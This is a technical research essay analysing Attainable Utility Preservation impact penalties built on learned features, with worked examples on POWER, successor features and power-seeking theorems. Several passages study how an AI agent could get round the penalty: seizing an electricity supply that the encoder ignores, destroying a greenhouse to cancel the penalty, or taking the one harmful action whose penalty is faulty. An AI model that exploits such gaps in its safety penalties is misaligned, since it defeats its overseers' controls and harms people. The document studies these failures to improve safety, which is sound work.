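The feature average can't be larger for a geometric reason. Each policy's list of discounted visits is a point in a space with one dimension per state. Vershynin (2014), in *Estimation in high dimensions*, describes the *width* of a set of points in some direction as the distance between two parallel planes, perpendicular to that direction, that just enclose the set. Averaging over random Gaussian directions gives the *Gaussian mean width*. When all variances equal 1, the average optimal value is exactly half the mean width of the set of visit lists. The feature average is half the mean width of that set's projection onto the span, and projecting a set never increases its mean width.

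The mean width doesn't change if every point shifts by the same amount, so time that all policies must spend in the same states adds nothing to an agent's power. Vershynin also points out that a single random direction usually gives a good estimate of the mean width of a high-dimensional set. This helps with estimating the level of power, but AUP with one auxiliary goal needs to estimate changes in it. If an agent can choose among 1,000 absorbing states, the best reward averages 3.24, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. Losing half of those states lowers the average by about 0.20, but there is a 1 in 2 chance that the best reward for a single random goal doesn't fall at all.

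### An agent that sees goals only through the features

Ollivier arrived at the feature average from a different problem, *zero-shot* reinforcement learning. An agent explores a world without rewards, then receives a reward function and has to act on it immediately. It can't prepare a policy for every possible reward function, so it summarises the one it receives in a short list of numbers, z, and follows the policy it has prepared for z. Ollivier asks how well such an agent can do on average over random rewards.

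Proposition 2 of the paper shows that the best policy for each list is the optimal policy for the average of all the reward functions that share that list. This follows because a fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over several reward functions equals its value on their average.

By Proposition 3, when the rewards are white noise and z is the list of best-fitting weights, that average is the feature reward with weights z. In this case, z is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix (Cov φ)⁻¹. Weights with this distribution are the *matched weights* that the lower bound requires.

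Together, the two propositions imply that the feature average measures how well an agent can do on all white-noise goals, including the parts outside the span, if it sees each goal only through its features. The shortfall from power over all goals is the value of the information that the features leave out. With two rooms, a robot that knows the average reward in each room, but not how the reward depends on the lamp, earns 0.40 per step on average, compared with 1.03 for a robot that knows all four rewards.

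These averages can hide large differences between individual goals. If the best-fitting reward for the left room is 2, the two lamp settings might be worth 3 and 1, or 10 and −6. A robot that sees only the 2 can't tell these goals apart, and the feature average counts them equally. Ollivier considers subtracting a penalty for this variance and shows that, for white noise, the penalty favours policies that spread their time over more states. AUP has no such correction, although the designers will eventually have one particular goal.

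Proposition 4 extends the result from white noise to every Gaussian distribution of rewards with mean zero, provided that the projection method matches the distribution. In one such distribution, rewards tend to change little from one state to the next, which is closer to how people think about most goals. If the designer uses such a distribution but still computes the weights by ordinary least squares, the average reward for a given list of weights is generally not the feature reward with those weights.

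It also fails for some distributions that are not Gaussian. Ollivier's counterexample is a distribution of single-goal rewards, each of which is nonzero in only one target state. Suppose there are three positions, numbered 1 to 3, and the reward is 1 at a target chosen uniformly from them. The only feature is the position number. The best-fitting weight is then the target's number divided by 14, which is different for each target. A robot that sees this weight and knows the reward distribution can work out where the target is and collect a reward of 1 at every step. A robot that maximises the feature reward always goes to position 3, because the weight is always positive, so it reaches the target only a third of the time.

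The lower bound can fail here too. A robot that can't leave position 3 collects 1/3 per step on average over the three goals, but its feature average is 3/7. Adding a constant feature, equal to 1 everywhere, would lower the feature average to 1/3. Even then, a robot that can go to any position has a feature average of only 2/3 per step, while a robot that sees the weights can still identify the target and collect 1.

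The lower bound requires only that the reward functions sharing the same weights average to the feature reward with those weights, so the rewards need not be Gaussian. Independent uniform rewards meet this condition when each feature marks a group of states. The best-fitting weight is then the group's average reward, and by symmetry every state in the group has the same expected reward given that weight. The upper bound holds for any reward distribution.

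### Why a lower bound is not enough

The AUP penalty depends on how the agent's abilities differ between two outcomes. Write G(s) for the shortfall at state s, s_a for the state after acting and s_∅ for the state after waiting. Then

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a) - V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_\varnothing) = \left(\mathbb{E}_w\left[V^*_{R_w}(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_w\left[V^*_{R_w}(s_\varnothing)\right]\right) + \left(G(s_a) - G(s_\varnothing)\right)$$

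The feature average tracks changes in the full average if the shortfall is about the same in both states, even if it is large. In the table of rooms, going from three rooms to two lowers POWER by 0.24 and the feature average by 0.20. Going from two rooms to one lowers them by 0.47 and 0.40. Each time, the feature average falls by about 85% as much as POWER, although the features account for less than half of the robot's power to begin with.

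But if the robot smashes the lamp, the lamp can only ever be off. With three rooms available, this lowers POWER from 1.27 to 0.85 and leaves the feature average unchanged, so the whole loss is in the shortfall.

The feature average can even rank two states in the wrong order. Suppose state X offers a choice of two absorbing states, each with its own feature, and state Y offers a choice of three absorbing states that all share one feature. Each feature is 1 in its own states and 0 elsewhere. The rewards for the five absorbing states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and so are the three feature weights.

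| State | Absorbing states on offer | POWER over all goals | Feature average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, with different features | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Y | 3, with the same feature | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Y gives the agent more power, but X has the higher feature average. The features don't distinguish the three options at Y, so every feature goal values them equally. Using the best-fitting weights wouldn't help, because the weight for Y's feature would then be the average of three uniform rewards, which still has a mean of 1/2. The bound doesn't help either, because the remainder average is zero at X and 1/4 at Y. These values equal the shortfalls, which produce the reversal.

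This can change which action an AUP agent prefers. Suppose waiting keeps all five absorbing states available, one action leads to X, and another leads to Y. Neither action can help any goal, so the penalty for each equals the average loss. Over all goals, the loss per step is 1/6 for X and 1/12 for Y. Over feature goals, it is 1/12 for X and 1/4 for Y. If the task reward is the same either way, an agent penalized over all goals would go to Y and keep three absorbing states available, while an agent penalized over feature goals would go to X and keep two.

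Reversals can still occur with white noise. A robot with two rooms and a working lamp has a POWER of 1.03 and a feature average of 0.40. If it traded the lamp for access to a third room, its POWER would fall to 0.85, but its feature average would rise to 0.60.

The feature average is guaranteed to track the full average in two situations. The first is when the remainder average is small in both states. Both shortfalls are then small too, and the error in the difference is at most the larger remainder average. The second is when choices that affect the features don't interact with choices that don't affect them. For example, suppose a robot chooses today between states with different features and tomorrow between states that share a feature, and tomorrow's options are the same whatever it does today. The two choices then contribute separately to its average ability because mean width is additive,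 another property given in *Continuous and Random Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes*. Losing one of today's options therefore changes both averages by the same amount, while losing one of tomorrow's changes only the full average.

The lamp comes close to this second situation as long as it works, since the robot can switch it on or off in any room. In a real environment, it's often hard to know whether an action will affect such details. An encoder discards information that was unimportant for its training objective, which may have nothing to do with whether the agent's actions change that information.

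### The weights matter even when nothing is missing

If the features can express every reward function, the remainder is always zero, and so is the shortfall. The feature average then equals the full average if the weights are matched. With other weights, the two averages can still disagree completely.

Suppose a room can stay cold, warm or hot permanently, and the encoder has three outputs with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The first output is always 1, the second is 1 if the room is warm or hot and 0 otherwise, and the third is 1 if the room is hot and 0 otherwise. The rewards are then w₁ for cold, w₁ + w₂ for warm, and w₁ + w₂ + w₃ for hot. Suitable weights can produce any three rewards, so the span is complete.

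If each weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in SafeLife, every goal rewards hot more than warm and warm more than cold. A robot that can choose between cold and warm has a feature average of 1 per step, and a robot stuck with a hot room has 1.5. Under white noise, however, the robot with a choice has a POWER of 0.56 and the stuck robot has zero. A robot that can set all three temperatures could also permanently lose cold and warm with no loss under any sampled goal.

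Matched weights fix this. If the rewards are independent with variance 1, then w₁ has variance 1, and w₂ and w₃ each have variance 2 because each is the difference between two rewards. Neighbouring weights have a covariance of −1, and each weight is negative half the time. A designer can estimate the required covariance matrix from the same data that trained the encoder.

Matched weights also make the feature average independent of how the encoder scales its outputs. If a designer halves one output, its matched weight doubles and the goals stay the same. With uniform weights, halving an output halves its influence on every goal. Ollivier finds a milder mismatch in VISR, a method that learns features while training policies for random weights. VISR scales every weight vector to length 1 instead of using the covariance of the features, so it optimises nearly, but not exactly, the average performance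 on white-noise rewards.

A designer may not want to match white noise. Suppose each room contains a log instead of a lamp, and the robot can leave any of 1,000 entries in it. With independent rewards for every combination, a robot confined to one room has a POWER of 3.24, and access to a second room raises this only to 3.43. Nearly all of its power is the ability to choose what to write in the log. The features don't include the log, and with matched weights the second room raises the feature average from zero to 0.02. The feature average tracks the full average poorly, but most people would say a measure of useful ability should put more weight on the second room than either average does.

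A large shortfall is therefore a problem only if it includes abilities the designers might need. Choosing which distinctions to keep is a separate problem. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) analyzes this problem mathematically for agents that have to act on new rewards.

### Optimising against the penalty

So far we have compared the averages in given states. But an AUP agent chooses which states to enter, and the penalty is part of what it optimises. A feature average that is accurate in most states can therefore be inaccurate in the states the agent chooses.

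*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) describes the penalty as a distance between outcomes, with one coordinate for each auxiliary goal. If an agent gains or loses options that differ only in the remainder, no coordinate changes, and the penalty is zero for every λ.

Whether the agent has a reason to seek such options depends on its task. If the task reward is a weighted sum of the features, options that differ only in the remainder don't help with the task, so the agent has no incentive to collect them. It may still destroy them along the way, as the robot with the desk-only encoder destroyed the vase. If the task reward depends on something the encoder discards, the agent also has an incentive to gain them. A robot rewarded for every lit lamp would benefit from taking control of the building's electricity supply, and if the encoder ignores lamps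 and wiring, the robot can do so without a penalty.

Adding the task reward to the auxiliary set would penalise this gain, but it would also penalise ordinary progress on the task. It would not help with goals in the remainder that are unrelated to the task.

A feature penalty can be accurate on average and still fail to stop an agent from gaining power. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions besides waiting. Each one increases its power by some amount between 0 and 1, and increases its task reward by the same amount, since power is useful for the task. The penalty equals the gain in power for 999 of these actions, but is zero for the remaining one, which gains 0.5. Across the 1,000 actions, the correlation between the penalty and the true gain is above 0.99, and the average error is 0.0005. With λ = 2, the weighted penalty is larger than the reward for each of the 999 actions, so the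 agent takes the remaining one, which gives a reward of 0.5 with no penalty.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result of this kind about an agent whose values approximate human values. Their world has finitely many states, and both sets of values lie between 0 and 1. The designers check only that the two disagree in at most a fraction β of states. An approximation is *catastrophic* if optimising for it ever more strongly always drives the expected human value to its lowest possible level. If human values differ between states and are below 1 in every state, a catastrophic approximation can pass the check whenever β allows disagreement in even a single state, which means β is at least one divided by the number of states.

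The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches. The best setting lets both trains go straight, which people value at 0.9, and the worst causes a crash, which they value at 0. The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the crash a value of 1, so it causes the crash. With twenty switches there would be over a million settings, and the designers would have to make sure the agent wasn't wrong about any of them. The requirement is less strict if some states are perfect, because an approximation of people's values then leads to catastrophe only if it is wrong about all of those states and at least one more.

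The theorem shows that a catastrophic approximation can pass the check, but not that training is likely to produce one. AUP also differs because its agent maximises a task reward minus a penalty, rather than the feature average. The agent could still do harm if the penalty is too low for just one harmful action that the task rewards well, even if the penalty is right in the state the agent ranks highest.

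*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes a more systematic way for this to happen. In its model, a state is a list of attributes that compete for limited resources, and an agent maximises a measure that increases with some attributes but leaves out others. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the measure.

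An AUP agent could make similar trades. Suppose its task requires it to block a doorway, which would reduce its ability to achieve several feature goals. If the encoder ignores a nearby greenhouse, the agent could cancel the penalty by destroying the greenhouse to open another route. The penalty gives it a reason to do this because it could then achieve those goals as well as if it had waited.

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues report that preserving optimal value for a single random reward also preserved it for the reward the designers wanted. This is evidence about the states those agents reached with the training they had. An agent that searches more widely for reward will find more states where preserving value for the random reward doesn't preserve it for the intended one, if such states exist.

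Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit how hard an agent optimises. One design they mention is the *quantiliser*, which picks at random from some top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. In the example with 1,000 actions, an agent that picks from the top tenth would take the action with the faulty penalty 1% of the time, rather than every time. However, it would usually take an action whose penalty is slightly larger than its reward. The protection also depends on faulty actions being rare. If the encoder ignores something that half of the agent's best plans would destroy, choosing among them at random will still destroy it half of the time.

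## How much of the average a few features can carry

The lower bound in the previous section holds even for useless features, so a designer can't use it to judge how much of an agent's power a given set of features captures. Ollivier's *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* answers a version of this question for agents that depart only slightly from some standard behaviour. In that setting, each feature contributes separately to the average, and we can identify which ones contribute most.

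### The gain from small changes in behaviour

The standard behaviour is a *reference policy* π₀, such as the policy that collected the training data. When the agent receives a reward function, it can change its behaviour, but it pays a penalty in each state for the difference between its new action probabilities and those of π₀. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t) - T\cdot\text{KL}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

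KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. T sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference policy π₀. The results below hold when T is large, which keeps the best policy close to π₀.

The agent's potential gain depends on *advantages*. The advantage of an action is its Q-value if the agent follows π₀ afterwards, minus the average Q-value of the actions π₀ would take in that state. Suppose a robot chooses once between two rooms worth 1 and 3, and the reference policy picks at random. The advantages are −1 and +1. With T = 10, the best policy picks the better room 55% of the time, which earns an extra 0.10 and incurs a penalty of 0.05, for a net gain of 0.05. If the rooms were worth 0 and 4, the advantages would double and the net gain would be about four times as large.

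In general, the net gain is close to 1/(2T(1−γ)) times the average squared advantage, with each state-action pair weighted by how often π₀ visits it. We call this average the *strength* of a reward function because it measures how strongly the reward distinguishes between actions.

Now suppose the agent has access to the reward only through d features. It projects the reward onto them, uses successor features to evaluate π₀ on the projection R_w, and shifts towards the actions with higher estimated values. Its gain is proportional to the strength of the full reward minus the strength of the remainder ξ. The gain can be negative for an individual goal, because the features may make the wrong action look better.

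Averaged over random rewards, the result is simpler. The projection and the remainder are uncorrelated, so their average strengths add up to that of the full reward, and the average gain depends only on the projection. If we rescale the features so that each has an average square of 1 and any two have an average product of 0, then

$$\text{average gain} \approx \frac{1}{2T(1-\gamma)}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\text{strength}(\varphi_i)$$

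Each feature contributes the strength it would have as a reward function on its own. (The paper's statement of the theorem omits the 2 that appears in its proof, but this doesn't affect the share that each feature carries.)

### Eigenvalues

We can write strength using a matrix that depends on the dynamics of the world and on π₀. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. Among reward functions with an average square of 1, the one that distinguishes most strongly between actions has strength λ₁, the largest eigenvalue. The second eigenvalue, λ₂, is the greatest strength among those uncorrelated with that one, and so on.

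The best d features are the first d eigenvectors, and together they contribute λ₁ + … + λ_d. Suppose a small world has eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 16. The best two features carry 12/16 of the gain an agent could make if it knew every reward exactly, and the worst two carry 2/16. An encoder is unlikely to find an eigenvector exactly, but a partial match still contributes. A single feature that mixes the first and last eigenvectors equally contributes 4.5, or 28% of the total.

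The paper proves that the same features are best for three different reward distributions. The first is white noise. The second rewards a single random goal, drawn with probability proportional to how often it occurs in the data, and gives rarer goals a larger reward. The third places a random number of such rewards, with random sizes and signs, around the world.

This agreement arises because strength is quadratic in the reward, so average strength depends only on the average products of rewards at pairs of locations. Those products are the same for white noise and single goals. For scattered rewards, they differ only by a scale factor and an added constant, and a constant reward doesn't favour any action. The agreement relies on the agent staying close to π₀ and doesn't hold for unrestricted policies.

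### Eigenvalues in three small worlds

The theorem says which features are best but not how quickly the eigenvalues fall, which depends on the world. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, computed them exactly for a grid world, a house with four rooms, and a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. They report how much of the agent's delayed advantages the best eight features miss. Squaring their errors gives the share of strength lost, and the rest is the share captured:

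| World | States | Share carried by the best eight features | Share if all eigenvalues were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 50 | 34% | 16% |
| Four rooms | 104 | 18% | 8% |
| Taxi | 400 | 4% | 2% |

The best eight features carry only about twice as much of the average as any eight would if the eigenvalues were equal. These worlds are small and have one reference policy each, so the share may differ in a game with billions of states. Still, these results are no evidence that a few features usually carry most of the average.

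The shares apply to rewards that depend only on the state, as AUP's auxiliary rewards do. They fall if each action in each state can also have its own random reward. In the grid world, which has four actions, 150 eigenvalues are then at least 1, however little the actions affect the future. These eigenvalues correspond to goals about the agent's own button presses, the same goals that made power over whole histories uninformative. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by computing each action's immediate reward directly and using features only for the action's later effects.

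The features can also miss a particular goal almost entirely without the average showing it. In the taxi game, delivering the passenger is easy to describe, but its reward is nonzero for only 4 of 2,400 combinations of state and action. The first 64 features account for 0.88% of this goal's strength, and features after the 256th account for 66%. Policies that always took the action with the highest estimated advantage gained almost nothing with 280 exact features and became optimal only with all 399.

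Tang and colleagues also prove that the leading features minimise the largest possible error over all rewards of a given size. This doesn't help much with the taxi, because the guarantee limits the size of the error, and a goal whose advantages are small can lose nearly all of them within that limit.

### Long and short horizons

The best features also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. A world simple enough to solve by hand shows why. Suppose 12 cells form a circle, and the reference policy steps clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. The eigenvectors are then waves, meaning rewards that rise and fall smoothly around the circle. If θ is the angle by which a wave advances from one cell to the next, its strength is

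$$\frac{\gamma^2\sin^2\theta}{(1-\gamma\cos\theta)^2}$$

Each wavelength in the table has two features, with peaks in different places. The shares are for both together.

| Discount factor | Wavelength of 12 cells | 6 cells | 4 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 27% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 74% | 18% | 6% |

With a short horizon, the agent's choice depends mostly on which neighbouring cell is better, so a reward that varies quickly from cell to cell matters more. With a long horizon, the agent can walk to a better region and stay near it. In a much larger circle, the strongest wave would be about 14 cells long when γ is 0.9 and 44 when γ is 0.99.

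*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* proves the general version for deterministic worlds. As γ approaches 1, the best features describe the largest-scale variation in reward. As γ approaches 0, they describe the finest detail, because the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its available actions.

A feature is "large-scale" here if it changes slowly as the agent moves through the world, so a feature of something physically small can qualify. Suppose that at each step the reference policy smashes a whole vase with probability 0.01, and a caretaker replaces a broken one with the same probability. At γ = 0.99, a feature that records whether the vase is whole has a strength of about 22, compared with about 12 for the strongest wave on the circle. The vase's condition is a good feature because one action changes the reward for a long time.

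### Why Bellman error can't identify good features

Designers might hope to identify good features by the errors in the learned values. A standard measure is the *Bellman error*, the mismatch between a state's estimated value and its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For values built from features, this mismatch is exactly the part of the reward that the features do not capture.

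For white-noise and single-goal rewards, the average squared Bellman error depends only on the number of independent features. In the circle at γ = 0.9, the two waves with a wavelength of 12 cells account for 57% of the gain, while the two with a wavelength of 2.4 cells account for less than 1%. Yet either pair alone leaves the average squared error at 10/12 of its value with no features.

This error is measured against the original reward. An AUP agent learns Q-values for the feature rewards themselves, and it could learn them perfectly even if no action affected any of the features. Low error on those rewards is necessary for an accurate penalty, but it isn't evidence that they were worth learning.

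### Features whose future depends only on themselves

Features are especially convenient if an agent can predict their future from their present values. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, give the exact condition. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy. The successor features are weighted sums of the features in the same state, with the same coefficients everywhere, exactly when one step of the dynamics turns every feature into a weighted sum of the features:

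$$P\varphi_i = \sum_j k_{ij}\varphi_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \psi = (I-\gamma K)^{-1}\varphi$$

Here K is the matrix of the coefficients k_ij and I is the identity matrix. The dynamics then preserve the span, and the long-run value of any feature reward is a weighted sum of the present features.

The simplest case is a feature that is an eigenvector of P. If its eigenvalue is λ, its successor feature is the feature multiplied by 1/(1−γλ). The waves on the circle are eigenvectors, and at γ = 0.9 a wave of 12 cells has a long-run value 4.5 times its present value in every cell. A feature that is 1 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere is not an eigenvector, because its long-run value is positive in every cell from which the agent can reach that one.

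Côté-Gauthier and colleagues tested the idea in a maze with 84 cells, using 128 features to describe 336 combinations of cell and action. Their agents earned close to the maximum reward before and after each change of goal, while two standard agents lost most of their reward at each change. But the new agents had the advantage of either a complete map beforehand or direct access to their position. The test also used many more than a few features, and only two goals.

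If the world is deterministic and every action, taken separately, preserves the span, AUP assigns zero penalty to any damage that doesn't show up in the features. This is because the current features determine everything the agent can do to them later, so two states with the same features have the same optimal value for every feature reward.

A span that the dynamics don't preserve can be more informative. Suppose an encoder records which room the robot is in but not whether it has the key to a locked room. Losing the key doesn't immediately change the features, but it lowers the best achievable reward for being in the locked room, so the penalty reflects the loss. The agent can learn this only if its value network's input includes whether the robot has the key, because the encoder's outputs are the same either way.

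### From small changes to unrestricted policies

All the eigenvalue results assume that the agent stays near the reference policy, and *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* says it is unclear how far the approximation extends in practice. POWER has no such restriction, because it uses the best policy for each goal, however far that policy is from the reference.

The difference can be large. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a mouse that can reach some cheese only through a corridor with walls of lava. Under a reference policy of moving at random, the mouse would probably step into the lava, so the corridor has a low value. An agent that picks the best action by those values never goes in. POWER would count the cheese as available, since a mouse following the best policy walks straight through.

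The theorem also assumes that the reference policy keeps returning to every state, so it doesn't cover permanent damage, which AUP is mainly meant to prevent. The vase example above needed the caretaker for this reason. Tang and colleagues instead weight states by discounted visits from a starting point, so their result on approximating advantages can include states the agent eventually leaves permanently.

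Without the restriction to small changes, different reward distributions favour different features. Ollivier shows this in the companion paper on zero-shot learning, for a world where the agent can jump from any state to any other. With white-noise rewards and only one feature, the best feature is zero in all but two states, with a large positive value in one and an equally large negative value in the other. The agent in effect looks up the reward in those two states and goes to the better one.

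Training leads to this narrow feature through a feedback loop. When the weight is positive, the agent goes to the state where the feature is highest and training raises it there; when the weight is negative, the agent goes to the state where the feature is lowest and training lowers it. The two extremes grow while every other state loses influence. Roughly the same thing happens in any world where the agent can reach every state and stay there, if γ is close to 1. It also happens with Gaussian rewards that vary smoothly, but the two states are further apart, because nearby states have similar rewards and looking up both would be redundant.

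A calculation with 100 states shows how much the restriction to small changes matters. As in the previous section, rewards are independent with variance 1 and γ is close to 1.

| Single feature | Share of the gain near π₀ | Feature average | Share of POWER (2.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero in two states only | 1/99 | 0.56 | 22% |
| +1 in half the states, −1 in the rest | 1/99 | 0.08 | 3% |

Near a reference policy that jumps at random, all 99 nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so the two features are equally good. For unrestricted policies, the narrow feature carries seven times as much POWER as the other. Eight features that compare nine states would carry 59% of POWER.

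But an AUP penalty based on the narrow feature would miss nearly every loss of power. If an action closed off the other 98 states, POWER would fall from 2.51 to 0.56, while the feature average would stay at 0.56. A feature average can therefore make up a large share of an agent's power without falling when that power is lost. The broad feature has the same problem, since its average stays the same as long as one state from each half remains.

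Single-goal rewards favour a different kind of feature, because the goal could be anywhere and a feature that is zero almost everywhere would usually be zero there. A single feature can be enough if it has a different value in every state, like the position number in the previous section. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of reward distributions to avoid narrow features, but says it isn't known how well this would work.

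### Encoders trained to reconstruct observations

An *autoencoder* is an encoder trained so that a second network can rebuild the observation from its outputs. The encoder used with AUP in SafeLife was an autoencoder, and *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) names autoencoders as one way to get the features for successor features.

The basic training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction. It doesn't include the transitions between states or the advantages of actions. Shuffling the training pictures would leave the objective unchanged, although the shuffled data would contain no information about what the agent can do. Two worlds that look alike would also give the same features even if they worked differently, for example if a door could be reopened in only one of them.

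Suppose each picture shows the vase in one pixel and a wall display in 100 pixels that brighten and dim together at random. An autoencoder with one output reduces its error most by recording the display. But no action affects the display, so its strength as a feature is zero, while the vase's is about 22.

An encoder may still do well by luck or with enough outputs, since things an agent can change are often large or common in the pictures. But experiments give some reason to prefer features based on transitions. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* cites a comparison that included autoencoders, in which the two methods that performed best on average both model how states follow one another.

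Designers can also check an encoder after training by treating each output as a reward, estimating its advantages under the policy that collected the data, and averaging the squared advantages. This would identify outputs that no action affects, like the display, but it couldn't measure the strength of anything the encoder had discarded.

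## When feature goals still favour keeping options open

An average over feature goals may get the direction of a loss right even when it gets the size wrong. We can therefore ask the weaker question of whether most feature goals favour the same choice as most unrestricted goals, rather than whether the two averages move together. This matters for AUP because losing an option lowers the attainable value of an auxiliary goal only if the best policy for that goal would have used the option. If an agent with γ close to 1 can lock one of two doors, the share of goals that favour going through that door is also the chance that locking it lowers the attainable value of a single random auxiliary goal.

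For unrestricted goals, Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain symmetries, at least as many ways of permuting rewards among states favour the side with more options as favour the other. But Turner pointed out in an online post in 2022 that people rarely choose rewards state by state. Pac-Man earns points for eating dots, and a robot hand earns reward for solving a Rubik's cube. Most permutations of these rewards would give one screen a high reward and a nearly identical screen a low one, with no rule behind the difference. Counting these permutations is of little use if nobody could have them as goals.

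### Three small gridworlds

Turner worked through three examples in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. In each, the agent starts between two paths, and its only objective is long-run average reward.

In the first, the agent can end up in one of two cells on the left or one of three on the right. The left side has a triangle, the right side has a circle and a star, and the other cells are blank. If every cell has its own reward, the 2021 theorem guarantees that at least half of the permutations favour going right (counting ties). If the rewards are all different, the exact share is 3/5.

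Now suppose the only features are the three shapes. A goal is a list of three weights, and blank cells are worth nothing. If the weights are positive and all different, the agent goes to the shape with the highest weight, which is on the right in two thirds of the permutations. The guarantee rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the features contain less information than the states.

The second world uses the agent's coordinates as features, so the reward is w₁x + w₂y. Going up from (0, 0) leads only to (0, 1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and some cells beyond it. Whenever a goal makes going up strictly better, swapping its two weights makes going right strictly better, so at least half of the goals still favour going right. For example, the share would be three quarters if (2, 0) were the furthest cell on the right and the weights were uniform between 0 and 1.

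The third world also uses coordinates, but the left path leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while the right path leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). Going left is better if both weights are negative, and going right is better if both are positive. Swapping the weights never turns one of these kinds of goal into the other, so the theorems guarantee nothing here.

### When relabelling still works

The first two worlds have something in common that the third lacks. Let σ be a relabelling that swaps each state on the smaller side with one on the larger side, and let τ be a swap of features. Turner's sufficient condition is that relabelling the states and then computing the features gives the same result as computing the features and then relabelling them:

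$$\varphi(\sigma(s)) = \tau\,\varphi(s)$$

It's enough for this to hold for every state s on the smaller side. In the first world, swapping the triangle's cell with the circle's and then reading off the features gives the same list as reading off the features and then swapping the triangle and circle entries. Everything on the smaller side therefore has a counterpart on the larger side, and swapping the weights turns any goal that favours the smaller side into one that favours the larger.

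In the third world, no swap of features can do this. Reordering the coordinates doesn't change their sum, which is negative everywhere on the left and positive everywhere on the right.

The more general condition concerns which goals are plausible. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, state it for a choice between a smaller set of outcomes A and a larger set B. Suppose there are n permutations such that, for every plausible goal that favours A,

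- each permutation gives a goal that favours B,
- each of these new goals is also plausible, and
- different permutations never give the same new goal, even when applied to different goals that favour A.

Then among the plausible permutations of any goal, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. The proof matches each goal that favours A with n goals that favour B, and no two goals share a match. The triangle has two counterparts on the right, so n is 2 and the share favouring B is at least 2/3.

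The second requirement applies only to goals that favour A, so adding plausible goals that favour B can't break it. Adding ones that favour A can, because their permuted versions must be plausible too. Turner thought that people's ways of specifying objectives are expressive enough for the requirement to hold in the relevant cases.

AUP automatically meets part of this requirement if the designer draws all the weights independently from one distribution, because every reordering of the weights is then as likely as the original. Finding an encoder whose features match the symmetries of the world is harder.

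Suppose an encoder describes the first world with three outputs: triangle plus circle, triangle minus circle, and star. These outputs can express exactly the same goals as the shape features. But if each weight is uniform between 0 and 1, the triangle is worth w₁ + w₂ and the circle w₁ − w₂, so the triangle is always worth more than the circle. The star is worth w₃, which exceeds w₁ + w₂ with probability 1/6. Five sixths of the goals therefore favour the smaller side, compared with one third before.

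The matched weights described earlier, which correspond to white-noise rewards, correct this. With them, twice as many goals favour the right as the left under either encoder. They also allow a looser condition than Turner's. A relabelling of the states only has to turn each feature into a weighted sum of the features and swap only states that are equally common in the data. Such a relabelling leaves the distribution of white noise unchanged, along with that of the feature rewards that fit it best. Goals that favour the smaller side therefore have equally likely counterparts that favour the larger side.

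### Which options the features merge

Turner notes that describing states with only two features can also weaken a tendency from 1,000 to 1 or more, under unrestricted rewards, to about 1 to 1. Suppose an agent can either stay alive in any of 1,000 states or die and remain in a single dead state. If each state has its own reward, staying alive is best in 1,000 out of 1,001 cases. If one feature marks being alive and the other marks being dead, half of all goals favour dying, because swapping the two features' weights reverses the preference.

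The reverse happened in the earlier frozen-screen example. When goals could depend on which buttons the agent pressed, the agent had 16 possible histories whether it froze the screen or kept it running. Choosing features that ignore the button presses reduces the 16 frozen histories to one.

| World | Share favouring the larger side, one reward per outcome | Share favouring it, one weight per feature |
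|---|---|---|
| Triangle against circle and star | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Frozen screen against running screen | 1/2 | 16/17 |
| Dead against alive | 1,000/1,001 | 1/2 |

These shares apply when the weights are positive and all different. Merging options strengthens the tendency if they are on the smaller side and weakens it if they are on the larger side. A designer can't tell from the number of features alone which will happen.

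Even in the last row, the AUP penalty for dying doesn't disappear. An agent that is alive can still choose to die later, so dying now only removes an option. If both weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1, dying reduces long-run reward under half of all goals, and the average loss across all goals is about 0.56 per step. There is therefore a 1 in 2 chance that dying causes no loss under a single auxiliary goal. With separate rewards for all 1,001 states, dying would almost certainly cause a loss under a single goal.

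All this assumes that there are several features to permute. With only one feature, there is only one way to order the weights, so there are no other orderings for a permutation argument to use. Every positive weight gives the same goal on a different scale, so either all of these goals favour keeping options open or none do.

### The sign of the weights

Turner's third gridworld shows that the theorems can fail when features take negative values. Negative weights cause a similar problem. If every weight is negative and the agent can reach a state where all the features are zero, it will prefer that state to collecting anything.

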